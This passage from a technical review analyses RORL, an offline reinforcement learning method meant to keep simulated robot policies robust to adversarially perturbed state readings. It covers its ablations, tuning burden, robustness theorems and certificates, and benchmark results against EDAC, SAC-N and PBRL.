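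The middle column may also understate what a penalty at recorded states can achieve. PBRL scores 89.6 on this dataset without attacks, and its penalty weight starts at 5, while this version of RORL starts at 1, so a weight tuned for recorded states might close part of the gap. Yang and colleagues also removed one component at a time, so the table doesn't show how robust SAC-10 would be with the OOD loss and no smoothing.

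Wen and colleagues provide further evidence with RO2O, a method that trains on a dataset and then continues with a limited amount of new experience. They removed each loss in turn on walker2d-medium and hopper-medium, with three training runs each. Without the OOD loss, unsupported actions made offline learning diverge, but removing it made little difference once the agent could collect its own data. This is as expected if the loss mainly corrects overestimates that the agent cannot test offline. RO2O shares two authors with RORL, so it is not an independent replication.

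### HalfCheetah and the number of critics

For every dataset from HalfCheetah, one of the three robots, Yang and colleagues turned off RORL's largest component by setting $\beta_{\text{ood}}$ to zero, because ten critics already made the values pessimistic enough. An and colleagues likewise found that SAC-N needed only ten critics on HalfCheetah but hundreds on Hopper. RORL on HalfCheetah is therefore SAC-10 with smoothing, and any difference from SAC-10 there must come from the smoothing. Yang and colleagues accordingly warn that the order of importance they found among RORL's components on walker2d-medium may not hold for other tasks.

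The number of critics matters more under attack than without one. On walker2d-medium, RORL performs about equally well with six, eight or ten critics when the state observations are exact, but ten critics are considerably more robust as the attack scale grows. Bai and colleagues also found that PBRL performs reasonably with six or more critics, but they tested it only on exact observations. Someone who chose the ensemble size by performance on exact observations might use six critics to save computation and not notice the lost robustness.

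Using more critics in RORL makes the standard deviation in the OOD loss less noisy. It also makes the Bellman target more pessimistic, because the expected minimum across critics falls as critics are added. If the critics' values were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation estimate would typically be off by about a third with six critics and a quarter with ten. The expected minimum would be about 1.27 standard deviations below the mean with six critics and 1.54 below with ten. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

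### The burden of tuning

Yang and colleagues fix some settings across all the walking tasks, including $\beta_Q=0.0001$ and $\tau=0.2$. They tune the weights of the policy smoothing and the OOD loss, the three perturbation scales, the number of samples and the schedule of $\lambda$. Their benchmark search ranges allow 324 combinations, not counting the choices for $\lambda$, although a user would not have to try them all.

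The strength of the OOD penalty varies most. The table gives the product $\beta_{\text{ood}}\lambda$ in the benchmark runs, with its starting and final values where it decays:

| Dataset | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---:|---:|
| random | 0.5 → 0.25 | 2.5 → 0.25 |
| medium | 1 → 0.05 | 0.01 |
| medium-replay | 0.05 → 0 | 0.01 |
| medium-expert | 1.5 → 0.5 | 0.01 |
| expert | 2 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.35 |

The penalty's starting strengths span a factor of 250, and the same kind of data can need very different strengths on different robots. Some of this variation makes sense, because expert data cover a narrow range of behaviour and so require the critics to extrapolate more, while the varied medium-replay data already include many neighbouring states. On hopper-medium-replay the penalty disappears after 100,000 steps, and RORL trains without it for the remaining 2.9 million.

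The right strength also depends on the purpose. For the attack experiments on walker2d-medium, the product starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.05, so even its final value is five times the benchmark setting. The perturbation scales are also larger. RORL's best clean scores and its robust scores therefore come from differently trained policies. On the antmaze tasks, RORL omits critic smoothing, uses independent Bellman targets and adds a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

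RO2O is also sensitive to such choices. Wen and colleagues report that the policy smoothing weight matters most and that even small changes to it can badly reduce performance, though the two values they searched, 0.1 and 1, differ tenfold. They suggest reducing the perturbation scale if the value estimates become too pessimistic.

For new tasks, Yang and colleagues recommend tuning the OOD loss first, then policy smoothing, then critic smoothing. A user short of memory or time can drop critic smoothing, since it contributes least and requires a lot of computation, and can sample fewer perturbed states. Judging the result without a simulator is harder, and a poor choice of settings on a task like walker2d-medium could reduce performance by more than smoothing improves it.

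### How far the penalty reaches

The OOD loss samples states only within $\varepsilon_{\text{ood}}$ of the data. This bound is 0.01 in the benchmark runs that use the loss and 0.03 in the attack experiments on Walker2d and Hopper. For the knee angle with a standard deviation of 0.3 radians, 0.03 is half a degree, while the strongest attacks shift the reading by 5.2 degrees. Outside the sampled range, any pessimism depends on how the networks extrapolate.

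Inside the box, the penalty has an effect only where the critics disagree. In the pillar example they agree about steering right at $\hat{s}$, so RORL's penalty there is close to zero, as is PBRL's. The car crashes because it is really at $s$. The min Q attack evaluates the action chosen at $\hat{s}$ in the true state $s$, but none of RORL's losses does.

RORL also applies this pessimism only during training. The deployed robot runs the policy without the critics, so it cannot use their disagreement to distinguish familiar readings from unfamiliar ones. RORL gives it no option to stop or hand over control, and the policy still outputs an action at every step even if a sensor fails completely. An engineer could keep the critics on board and raise an alarm when they disagree, but a false reading that resembles ordinary data, like the one in the pillar example, would not trigger it.

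## What has been proved about robustness and error

Tests cover only particular attacks, but two theorems bear on RORL more generally. Zhang and colleagues bound how much any attacker can reduce a policy's return. Yang and colleagues bound how far a simplified RORL falls short of the best policy, but only when the state readings are exact.

### How a change in actions limits the loss

Zhang and colleagues measure a change in the policy's actions by the total variation distance:

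$$D_{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a|P(a)-Q(a)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. Let $D$ be the largest distance between $\pi(\cdot|s)$ and $\pi(\cdot|\hat{s})$ over all states $s$ and all allowed readings $\hat{s}$, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward in absolute size. Their theorem is

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde{V}(s)\big]\le 2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}\,D$$

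where $V$ is the policy's value with exact readings and $\tilde{V}$ its value under the worst attacker in the state-adversarial MDP. They derive it from an earlier theorem by Achiam and co-workers, but a more direct argument leads to nearly the same place:

1. A policy that reads false states behaves like some other policy that reads true ones. The loss is therefore the difference in return between two ordinary policies.
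2. Start both policies in the same state. Their action distributions differ by at most $D$, so one can pair their random choices so that they pick the same action with probability at least $1-D$.
3. While their actions agree, they visit the same states and earn the same rewards. The chance that they have parted by step $t$, counting from zero, is at most $(t+1)D$.
4. Once they have parted, their rewards differ by at most $2R_{\max}$ per step. Adding up the discounted differences gives $2R_{\max}D\sum_t(t+1)\gamma^t=2R_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)^2$.

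This constant is slightly larger than the published one, which is too small. The published proof appears to omit a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the term for immediate rewards. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step until its first wrong move, then loses 1 at that step and every later one. At $\gamma=0.5$, its return is 2 if it never errs. An attacker who raises the chance of a wrong move at each step from 0 to 1 per cent lowers the return by 0.079. The published bound allows a loss of at most 0.06, and the corrected one allows 0.08.

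The slip hardly matters at $\gamma=0.99$, where the constant is 19,802 in one version and 20,000 in the other. Returns lie between $-100R_{\max}$ and $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can reduce the return by more than $200R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01. For a policy with normally distributed torques and $\sigma=0.2$, this means the worst reading can move the average torque by no more than 0.005. In the earlier example, where the average moves from 0.5 to 0.1, $D$ is 0.68 and the bound on the loss is about $13{,}700R_{\max}$.

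A cleverer proof could not tighten the bound much, because at $\gamma=0.99$ the machine in the example loses about half of the possible $200R_{\max}$ when the chance of a wrong move is 1 per cent. A much tighter bound would need an assumption about how well the system recovers from mistakes, and walking robots recover badly from falls.

RORL's policy smoothing pushes down the theorem's $D$, because $D_{TV}\le\sqrt{D_J/2}$. But guaranteeing $D\le0.01$ through this inequality requires a Jeffreys divergence of at most 0.0002 at every state. With $\beta_P=0.1$, a divergence of that size adds only 0.00002 to the policy's loss, so training puts very little pressure on the divergence to fall that low. The loss also averages over recorded states, while the theorem's $D$ is a maximum over all states. And RORL finds its worst neighbour by sampling, which gives a lower bound on $D$ but no upper bound.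 Zhang and colleagues also train with convex relaxations, which replace the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds and so give a true upper bound on the change in action at a given state.

If the robot carries out the policy's mean action, the policy is deterministic, and any change in the action, however slight, makes $D$ equal to 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by adding Gaussian noise to the action, but the bound then applies to the noisy policy.

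The theorem only weakly supports using the action diff attack as a test, because a small $D$ guarantees a small loss but a large $D$ doesn't imply a large one.

A policy can lose little under attack and still perform poorly. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state example, acting at random earns 50 from every state with or without an attacker. Under the worst attack, always taking the first action earns 100 from two of the states and nothing from the third. They prove that no policy based on the current reading alone matches or beats both policies from every state, so there may be no best policy under attack.

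### The confidence penalty in RORL's theorem

Yang and colleagues' theorem concerns linear MDPs. In such a problem, every state-action pair has a known list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in them. The Q-function then has the form $\phi(s,a)^\top w$, and learning it from $m$ recorded steps is a linear regression. Two quantities matter:

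$$\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(s_i,a_i)\phi(s_i,a_i)^\top,\qquad \Gamma(s,a)=\beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

The feature covariance $\Lambda$ measures how much data the dataset has in each direction of feature space. The confidence penalty $\Gamma$ is large for pairs whose features lie in directions with little data. The factor $\beta$ depends on the episode length $T$, $d$ and the required confidence, but not on $m$. If every pair has its own feature, $\Lambda$ is a table of counts and the penalty is $\beta/\sqrt{n}$, similar to the disagreement among critics that Bai and colleagues derive for the tabular case.

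Suppose $\Gamma$ is at least as large as the error in every estimated Bellman target. Subtracting it then gives values that are never too high and at most $2\Gamma$ too low. The learned policy picks the highest of these values, so it can fall behind the optimal policy $\pi^*$ only through excessive pessimism about the steps that $\pi^*$ would take:

$$\text{shortfall}\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

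Yang and colleagues state the bound without the factor of 2 that this argument produces, which makes no difference when comparing two methods.

For PBRL, the sampled unsupported pairs add a second matrix of the same form to $\Lambda$. The theory needs the sum to be positive definite, meaning that it contains a positive amount in every direction. Yang and colleagues object that nobody can guarantee this, because the data cover little of the space and the samples stay close to the data. Their remedy is the smoothing loss. For a perturbed state $\hat{s}$, write $z=\phi(\hat{s},a)-\phi(s,a)$. The squared difference in value is then $(z^\top w)^2$, and averaging it over the samples around each recorded step adds this matrix:

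$$\Lambda_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}z_{ij}z_{ij}^\top$$

The matrix's quadratic form is zero for a nonzero vector $y$ only if $y$ is orthogonal to every $z_{ij}$. If the differences around even one recorded step span all $d$ dimensions, no such $y$ exists, so the matrix is positive definite.

In Yang and colleagues' special case, the features are the state, $\phi(s,a)=s$. The coordinates of $z$ are then independent and uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, each with variance $\varepsilon^2/3$, so $\Lambda_{\text{smooth}}$ is approximately $m\varepsilon^2/3$ times the identity matrix. With 1,000 steps and $\varepsilon=0.05$, smoothing adds 0.83 in every direction.

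Adding a positive definite matrix to $\Lambda$ lowers $\Gamma$ for every pair with nonzero features. The table shows how the 0.83 affects a feature of length 1 that points along one axis of the data.

| Amount in $\Lambda$ along that axis | Penalty without smoothing | Penalty with smoothing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | $0.100\beta$ | $0.0996\beta$ |
| 1 | $1.00\beta$ | $0.74\beta$ |
| 0.1 | $3.16\beta$ | $1.04\beta$ |

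RORL has a tighter bound than PBRL in the sense that its penalty is smaller everywhere, so the sum of the penalties along the optimal policy's path is smaller too. Nearly all of the improvement comes where there is very little data.

### Where the extra certainty comes from

The algebra is sound, but a smaller penalty is an improvement only if it still covers the error. To show that it does, Yang and colleagues split the error into three parts and remove two of them by assumption. The third is chance variation in the recorded rewards and next states, which standard statistics cover.

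The theorem leaves out the error in the targets for unsupported state-action pairs. It sets each target to the correct Bellman value, which would make invented samples as good as real data. The actual algorithm doesn't have that value, so it uses the critic's current value minus a penalty.

The remaining part is the bias that smoothing introduces. Yang and colleagues treat it as roughly zero, arguing that training enforces a smooth value function, so neighbouring states have nearly equal Bellman values. But those values also depend on the environment's rewards and dynamics, which training cannot smooth. Even a small difference between neighbours does not make the bias negligible. The bias contains a sum of about $m\varepsilon^2/3$ times the true slope of the value. Where there are no other data, the inverse covariance divides this sum by $m\varepsilon^2/3$, so the $\varepsilon$ cancels and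 the whole slope remains.

Suppose a state has two coordinates, the second is zero in every recorded step, and the true value rises by 10 per unit of that coordinate. Without unsupported samples, the data contain no information about this slope, so the smoothing loss sets the estimated slope to zero, and the error one unit away is 10. The theorem's penalty there is $1.1\beta$ with a thousand steps and $0.035\beta$ with a million, even if the million are copies of a single step. The claimed uncertainty therefore shrinks as steps are added, while the error stays at 10. Adding one unsupported sample per recorded step, each with a correct target, would only halve the error.

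In this special case, the smoothing loss is ordinary ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights towards zero. Its bias is small if the true value is nearly flat in the directions without data. The certainty then comes from assuming flatness, so the bound is reliable only where that assumption holds. On the robots, the assumption fails near a fall or a foot's contact with the ground.

The special case $\phi(s,a)=s$ is also odd for a theory of decisions, because it gives every action in a state the same value. If the features are the state and the action side by side, perturbing the state leaves the action coordinates of $z$ at zero. Smoothing then adds nothing in the action directions, which are where offline learning is short of data. Yang and colleagues argue, plausibly, that neural networks are random and nonlinear enough to satisfy the spanning condition, but they don't show how much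 smoothing adds in the weakest direction.

The comparison with PBRL also has a gap, because it requires PBRL's matrix to be positive definite, which the paper says nobody can guarantee. Without that condition, PBRL has no finite bound to improve on, but that is also the only case in which PBRL needs the repair.

Even without these problems, the theorem would describe a different algorithm from RORL. RORL's actual smoothing loss is asymmetric and keeps only the worst sample, so it doesn't yield a fixed covariance matrix. The theory also gives smoothing a weight of 1, while the experiments use 0.0001. With the experimental weight, a million steps and the benchmark scale of 0.01, smoothing in the special case would add about 0.003 to the matrix in each direction, less than a single recorded step with a feature of length 1 adds in that feature's direction. The theorem includes neither an attacker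 nor the policy's smoothing loss, which on average protects against attacks more than the critic's does. The result concerns clean performance and doesn't support the claim that RORL withstands false readings.

### Certificates from added noise

A certificate is a guarantee computed for a particular trained policy. The most general way to get one is to add random noise to the observations. An attacker's shift that is small relative to the noise then changes the distribution of noisy observations only slightly, which limits how much the policy's average behaviour can change.

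Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this to Q-functions with a finite set of actions. They average each action's value over normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and take the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the best and second-best averages, rescaled so that the lowest possible value is 0 and the highest is 1. The action cannot change as long as the shift has Euclidean length at most

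$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big]$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.7$ and $q_2=0.5$, this radius is 0.026. Euclidean length combines the shifts in all coordinates, so for a 17-coordinate observation like Walker2d's, this radius allows every coordinate to shift at once by only $\varepsilon=0.006$. More noise enlarges the factor $\sigma$ but makes the two actions harder to tell apart, so the radius is largest at an intermediate noise level. In practice, Wu and colleagues estimate the averages from samples, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence.

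Keeping the same action at one state is not yet a guarantee about the return. For that, Wu and colleagues treat the observations of a whole episode as a single long input. If the attacker may shift each of $H$ observations by a length of up to $\varepsilon$, the total shift has length up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$. The $p$-th percentile of the return under attack is then at least the $p'$-th percentile of the return with noise alone, where

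$$p'=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/\sigma\big)$$

Over a thousand-step episode, this guarantee is weak unless the noise is very large. On Walker2d, an attack that changes each coordinate by up to 0.01 can have a length of 0.041 at each step. With noise of 0.41 standard deviations on every coordinate, the median return under attack is guaranteed only to reach the 0.08th percentile of the noisy policy's returns without an attack. Raising that to the 38th percentile takes noise of 4.1 standard deviations, which would obscure the state readings. Yang and colleagues test attacks of up to 0.3 per coordinate.

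Certificates are more practical on shorter or simpler tasks. Wu and colleagues certified nine training methods on two Atari games, a driving task and CartPole, and found that the certified lower limits on return were often close to the returns under real attacks.

Noise certificates for image classifiers compare two normal distributions of the same shape. In a reinforcement learning episode, however, an attacker can choose each shift after seeing how the noise affected earlier steps, so the combined observations no longer follow such a distribution. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still proves a bound on total reward, with no assumptions about the policy's form. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also limits the size of the whole sequence of shifts, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have larger certified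 radii.

In principle, one could add noise to a RORL policy's observations and certify the resulting policy. The certificate would cover the noisy policy, not the original, and would require running the noisy policy many times to estimate its return, which an offline user cannot do.

### A certificate computed from offline data

Yao and Du (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove the need for those runs. Their preprint addresses policies trained offline and attacked at test time. (COPA, another certificate for offline learning that they describe, covers poisoned training data instead.)

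Yao and Du draw many sequences of noise, each of which turns the trained policy into a slightly different noisy one. A method called CoinDICE estimates each noisy policy's return from the dataset, with a confidence interval. It reweights the recorded rewards according to how much more or less often the noisy policy would visit each state-action pair than that pair appears in the dataset. Yao and Du then sort the estimates and apply the percentile formula. They state that the original analysis carries over to the offline setting, but the returns are now estimates, and the percentile formula does not account for their error.

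The experiments tested BCQ policies on CartPole, HalfCheetah and Reacher. The confidence intervals were about as long as those from CROP, which does run the policy, and became shorter with more data. Training with CQL instead of BCQ made little difference. On CartPole, where the average reward per step is 1, adding attacked observations to the training data shortened the interval from 0.0648 to 0.0161 per step but also lowered the average reward.

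The length of an interval measures how precisely the method has estimated the return, not how much an attacker could reduce it. A policy that reliably does badly would also have a short interval. Yao and Du do not report the certified returns themselves, so their experiments don't show how strong a guarantee an offline-trained policy can get.

The reweighting also needs recorded examples of whatever the noisy policy does, and, as is usual in offline learning, the data may not include them. In the pillar example, noise on the position reading sometimes makes a car on the left steer right and crash. The logs contain no such crash, so the estimate can miss the outcome that the certificate is meant to rule out.

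## RORL against EDAC and SAC-N on benchmark tasks

No theorem or certificate guarantees that a RORL policy withstands false readings, so the evidence that it does comes from tests in simulation. Yang and colleagues first compared RORL with other offline methods on exact readings. They then attacked RORL, EDAC and SAC-N, giving each method ten critics.

### Scores with exact readings

The first comparison covers 15 D4RL datasets, five for each walking robot. Yang and colleagues copied EDAC's scores from An and colleagues' paper. They also retrained EDAC and SAC-N with ten critics each, labeled EDAC-10 and SAC-10. They did not list scores for SAC-N with its full number of critics, but An and colleagues report them for the same datasets. The table averages all these scores by robot.

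| Method | Critics | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RORL | 10 | 74.0 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 85.7 |
| EDAC, published | 10 or 50 | 73.7 | 89.7 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| SAC-N, published | 10 to 500 | 74.3 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| PBRL | 10 | 59.7 | 84.8 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| EDAC-10 | 10 | 69.8 | 71.7 | 72.3 | 71.2 |
| SAC-10 | 10 | 73.8 | 27.4 | 51.1 | 50.8 |

RORL's average score is 2.8 points higher than EDAC's published average and 3.2 points higher than that of full-size SAC-N. The three score about the same on HalfCheetah. Nearly 60% of RORL's lead over EDAC comes from Walker2d, and the largest difference is on walker2d-medium, where RORL scores 102.4 and EDAC scores 92.5. Choosing the better of EDAC and SAC-N for each dataset would give an average of 84.2, which is 1.5 points below RORL's.

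Tuning may explain part of RORL's small lead. An and colleagues searched nine combinations for EDAC (three ensemble sizes and three diversity weights) and usually three or four ensemble sizes for SAC-N. RORL's hyperparameter ranges allow at least 324 combinations, and picking the best of many noisy results tends to overstate a method's performance.

Two groups' runs of the same method can also differ by almost as much as RORL's average lead. On six of the HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets, the published EDAC results used ten critics and $\eta=1$, which are EDAC-10's default settings. EDAC-10's scores on those datasets are in effect a second group's re-run of EDAC, with the observations normalised. The re-run averages 2.3 points lower than the original, and ranges from 9.9 points lower on walker2d-random to 6.9 higher on walker2d-medium-replay.

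The walker2d-medium result is harder to dismiss, because the standard deviation across RORL's four runs is only 1.4. So when state readings are exact, RORL is at least about as good as the best earlier ensembles, and probably better on some Walker2d data.

### Ten critics instead of hundreds

RORL's clearer advantage is that it works with ten critics on every dataset. SAC-N needs 500 on hopper-medium. With ten critics (SAC-10), it scores 0.8, the same as plain SAC with two, while RORL scores 104.8. SAC-10 also fails on hopper-medium-expert and hopper-expert, where it scores 6.1 and 1.1. It reaches 102.9 on hopper-medium-replay because the critics extrapolate less when the data are varied. An and colleagues found that five critics or fewer were enough on the replay datasets.

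On walker2d-medium, SAC-10 averages 46.7 with a standard deviation of 45.3 over four runs. Two runs at about 92 and two near 1 would produce those figures, so SAC-10 probably either learns this task well or fails completely. This matters for interpreting its later results under attack.

The reduction in critics is smaller against EDAC, which needs more than ten only on Hopper. EDAC-10's average of 71.2 makes the difference look larger than it is, because nearly half of its shortfall from published EDAC comes from HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where both versions use the same number of critics.

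Two datasets account for most of that part. On halfcheetah-random, EDAC-10 scores 13.4 and published EDAC scores 28.4. On walker2d-expert, EDAC-10 scores 57.8, with a standard deviation of 55.7, and published EDAC scores 115.1. An and colleagues used $\eta=0$ on the first and $\eta=5$ on the second, so the default of $\eta=1$ is a likelier cause of the low scores than too few critics. With the published scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and EDAC-10's scores on Hopper, a ten-critic EDAC would average 76.9.

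Using fewer critics does seem to hurt EDAC on Hopper. EDAC-10 scores 103.6 on the medium data, but only 58.1 on medium-expert and 77.0 on expert, while EDAC with 50 critics scores about 110 on each of those last two datasets.

### Running times

Fewer critics do not make RORL cheaper to train than EDAC, because RORL evaluates its ten critics on many perturbed states. Yang and colleagues timed a thousand training steps on hopper-medium:

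| Method | Seconds per 1,000 steps | GPU memory (GB) | Hours for 3 million steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAC-10 | 12.7 | 1.3 | 11 |
| EDAC | 17.9 | 1.8 | 15 |
| RORL | 29.6 | 2.1 | 25 |
| CQL | 32.4 | 1.4 | 27 |
| PBRL | 103.0 | 1.8 | 86 |

The last column extrapolates the measured times to three million steps. PBRL's published scores come from runs of one million steps, which would take about 29 hours. Like RORL, PBRL has ten critics and samples unsupported actions, so its code accounts for much of its slowness. Yang and colleagues attribute RORL's speed to evaluating the critics in parallel.

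RORL takes 65 per cent longer than EDAC and uses slightly more memory. Comparing it with full-size SAC-N requires combining measurements from two machines, using CQL as the common reference. An and colleagues found SAC-N with 500 critics 15 per cent slower than CQL, while RORL is 9 per cent faster than CQL in the table. RORL therefore takes about four-fifths as long as SAC-N. It also needs less than half the memory.

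Tuning multiplies these run times. On one GPU, running each of EDAC's nine combinations once would take under six days, while running a tenth of RORL's 324 combinations once would take about 33 days.

### Robot hands and mazes

Yang and colleagues also tested RORL on Adroit, a set of D4RL tasks where a simulated robot hand handles a pen, a hammer, a door or a ball. Each task has three datasets. The human data consist of 25 demonstrations, the cloned data mix these demonstrations with steps from a policy that imitates them, and the expert data come from a well-trained policy. The table gives one average score for the human and cloned data across all four tasks, and another for the expert data.

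| Method | Human and cloned (8 datasets) | Expert (4 datasets) |
|---|---:|---:|
| RORL | 9.6 | 103.8 |
| PBRL | 14.5 | 111.4 |
| EDAC | 17.7 | 30.6 |
| Imitation of the data | 11.7 | 86.7 |

RORL scores lower than plain imitation on the human and cloned data. Its weakest result there relative to the other methods is on pen-cloned, where it scores 35.7 against 74.9 for PBRL and 68.2 for EDAC. On the expert data, it does far better than EDAC, which fails on three of the four tasks. However, RORL scores only 47.8 on the expert ball-moving task, where imitation scores 101.3.

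Yang and colleagues point out that RORL is among the top two methods on six of the 12 datasets. RORL's scores on three of those six are 2.3, 1.7 and 0.0, so no method has learned much on them. PBRL has a higher average than RORL in both columns, so adding smoothing and perturbed states to a PBRL-style penalty brings no overall gain on the hand tasks, at least with exact state readings.

RORL's lead is narrower on the antmaze tasks, where it averages 65.1 over six datasets against 63.0 for IQL. The whole lead comes from the smallest maze, where RORL scores 96.7 and 90.7 on the two datasets and IQL scores 87.5 and 62.2. In the largest maze, RORL scores lower than IQL, with 16.3 and 41.0 against 39.6 and 47.5. The comparison includes neither EDAC nor SAC-N. Because RORL's antmaze version lacks critic smoothing, the scores are also weak evidence about conservative smoothing as a whole. Adding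 both smoothing losses to IQL raised its average by one point, to 64.0.

### Scores under attack

For the attack experiment, Yang and colleagues trained RORL, EDAC-10 and SAC-10 on the medium dataset of each walking robot, four times per method. They tested every policy under all five attacks, at scales from 0 to 0.3. These are the robust scores:

| Robot and method | Random | Action diff | Action diff, mixed-order | Min Q | Min Q, mixed-order | Average |
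|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah: RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.2 | 43.6 |
| HalfCheetah: EDAC-10 | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| HalfCheetah: SAC-10 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 34.2 | 39.8 | 25.7 | 41.1 |
| Walker2d: RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| Walker2d: EDAC-10 | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 | 59.7 |
| Walker2d: SAC-10 | 48.2 | 37.0 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 18.5 | 31.2 |
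| Hopper: RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 | 60.7 |
| Hopper: EDAC-10 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 | 49.9 |
| Hopper: SAC-10 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 0.95 |

RORL has the highest average score on each of the three robots, ahead of the next best method by 2.5 points on HalfCheetah, 11.5 on Walker2d and 10.8 on Hopper.

Under random noise, RORL comes last on HalfCheetah and slightly behind EDAC-10 on Walker2d. Yang and colleagues conclude that random noise is not effective against ensemble methods. That fits the Walker2d results but not those on Hopper, where EDAC-10 scores 103.6 with exact readings but averages 72.2 under noise. RORL's advantage against sensor noise therefore depends on the robot.

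At the other extreme, mixed-order min Q badly damages every policy that had learned its task. The weighted robust scores help show how badly. If the return fell in a straight line as the attack scale grew, the plain score $R$ and the weighted score $W$ would fix both ends of the line:

$$\text{return at scale }0=4R-3W,\qquad \text{return at scale }0.3=3W-2R$$

For RORL on Walker2d, $R=43.3$ and $W=26.7$, so the line falls from about 93 to about −7. It also ends slightly below zero on HalfCheetah and Hopper. The real curves may not be straight, but RORL probably keeps almost nothing at the largest scale under this attack. Its Walker2d average of 43.3 comes mainly from the smaller scales.

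### Separating robustness from skill

On Walker2d, RORL keeps more of its return than EDAC-10 under all four attacks other than random noise. This lead does not come from a better policy before the attack. Under random noise, each method's plain and weighted scores are equal, at 94.1 for RORL and 95.1 for EDAC-10, so noise hardly affects either policy and both must start at about those levels. EDAC-10 also uses the settings that An and colleagues chose for this dataset, so it is not a weakened baseline.

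RORL's lead is largest under action diff, the kind of attack it trained on, at 23 and 20 points for the two versions. Under the two versions of min Q, the lead is 9 and 7 points. The smaller of these, 7.4 points before rounding, is against mixed-order min Q, the most damaging attack.

SAC-10's average of 31.2 on Walker2d mostly reflects how well its runs learned the task. If two of its four runs had failed in training and scored about 1 throughout, the other two would average around 61 under attack, slightly above EDAC-10 and ten points below RORL. In that case, SAC-10 is about as robust as EDAC-10 when its training succeeds.

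The Hopper figures for SAC-10 don't measure robustness because the policy fails even with unperturbed states. The attack that most damages the other methods raises SAC-10's score from 0.79 to 1.36. SAC-N with 500 critics would score about 100 on this dataset without an attack, but how much of that it would keep under attack is unknown.

HalfCheetah is the best test of smoothing, because RORL there is SAC-10 with smoothing added. Smoothing raises the score by 2.5 to 3.9 points under the four targeted attacks and lowers it by 1.5 points under random noise. If those averages hold up, smoothing does help against targeted attacks, but the gain is small compared with the remaining damage, since RORL still drops from 58.6 under random noise to 28.2 under mixed-order min Q.

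The robust scores have no measure of spread between runs, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is hard to judge. The shaded bands on the plotted curves cover only half a standard deviation, which makes the methods look more separated than the usual full standard deviation would.

### Exchanging the critics

The min Q scores in the table come from attacks that use each method's own critics, which may mislead the attacker. Yang and colleagues therefore also attacked EDAC using RORL's critics and RORL using EDAC's.

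Under the largest min Q attack on walker2d-medium, RORL's lead over EDAC grew from 37.3 points when the attacker used each method's own critics to 51.2 points when it used the same critics against both. Yang and colleagues explain that EDAC's critics may still be uneven between neighbouring states and so mislead the attacker, while RORL's smoother critics make damaging perturbations easier to find.

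The table therefore probably understates RORL's advantage over EDAC under min Q and may overstate how well EDAC withstands such attacks. A stricter test would report each policy's lowest score over all available critics.

The exchange still has one weakness, because both sets of critics were trained offline on the same data. The Robust Sarsa attack, which fits a new critic to the finished policy, might find more damaging state perturbations for both methods, and the exchange doesn't show whether their ranking would stay the same.

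### Small perturbations and the price of robustness

RORL's clean average of 85.7 comes from policies trained with perturbations of at most 0.01, smaller than those in the attack experiment. A user who wants both a high clean score and some protection needs to know how these benchmark policies perform when given false readings.

Yang and colleagues attacked RORL, EDAC-10 and SAC-10 on six datasets at scales up to 0.05, again with four training runs. For the knee angle in the earlier example, 0.05 is just under one degree, which is closer to a working sensor's error than an attack at 0.3. RORL performed best up to a certain scale, and EDAC-10 and SAC-10 declined faster on most datasets and under most attacks. RORL's default training therefore gives some protection against errors several times larger than those it trained on. However, the comparison again included SAC-10, and EDAC-10 used $\eta=1$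 on all six datasets.

Training RORL for stronger attacks seems to lower its performance somewhat when the readings are exact. On walker2d-medium, the benchmark policy scores 102.4 and the attack-trained policy scores about 94. On halfcheetah-medium, the benchmark policy scores 66.8, while a straight-line estimate from the random-noise scores puts the attack-trained policy at 62, compared with 66 for EDAC-10 and 67 for SAC-10. These estimates are based on averages, but they agree with RORL's last place under random noise on that robot.

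### How far the comparison is fair

The ten-critic limit disadvantages SAC-10 on Walker2d and both SAC-10 and EDAC-10 on Hopper, but neither method on HalfCheetah. EDAC-10 still learned hopper-medium well, so its result there is informative, but more critics might have made it more robust, as they did for RORL on Walker2d.

Yang and colleagues also chose RORL's settings specifically for the attack experiment, while EDAC-10 and SAC-10 kept their usual ones. This is a reasonable test of whether adding a defence helps, since neither baseline has a setting made for perturbed readings. But they don't describe a separate set of attacks for choosing RORL's settings. If they used the same five attacks that they report, the results are somewhat biased towards RORL. The experiment also doesn't show that conservative smoothing is the best defence to add, because neither baseline has a defence.

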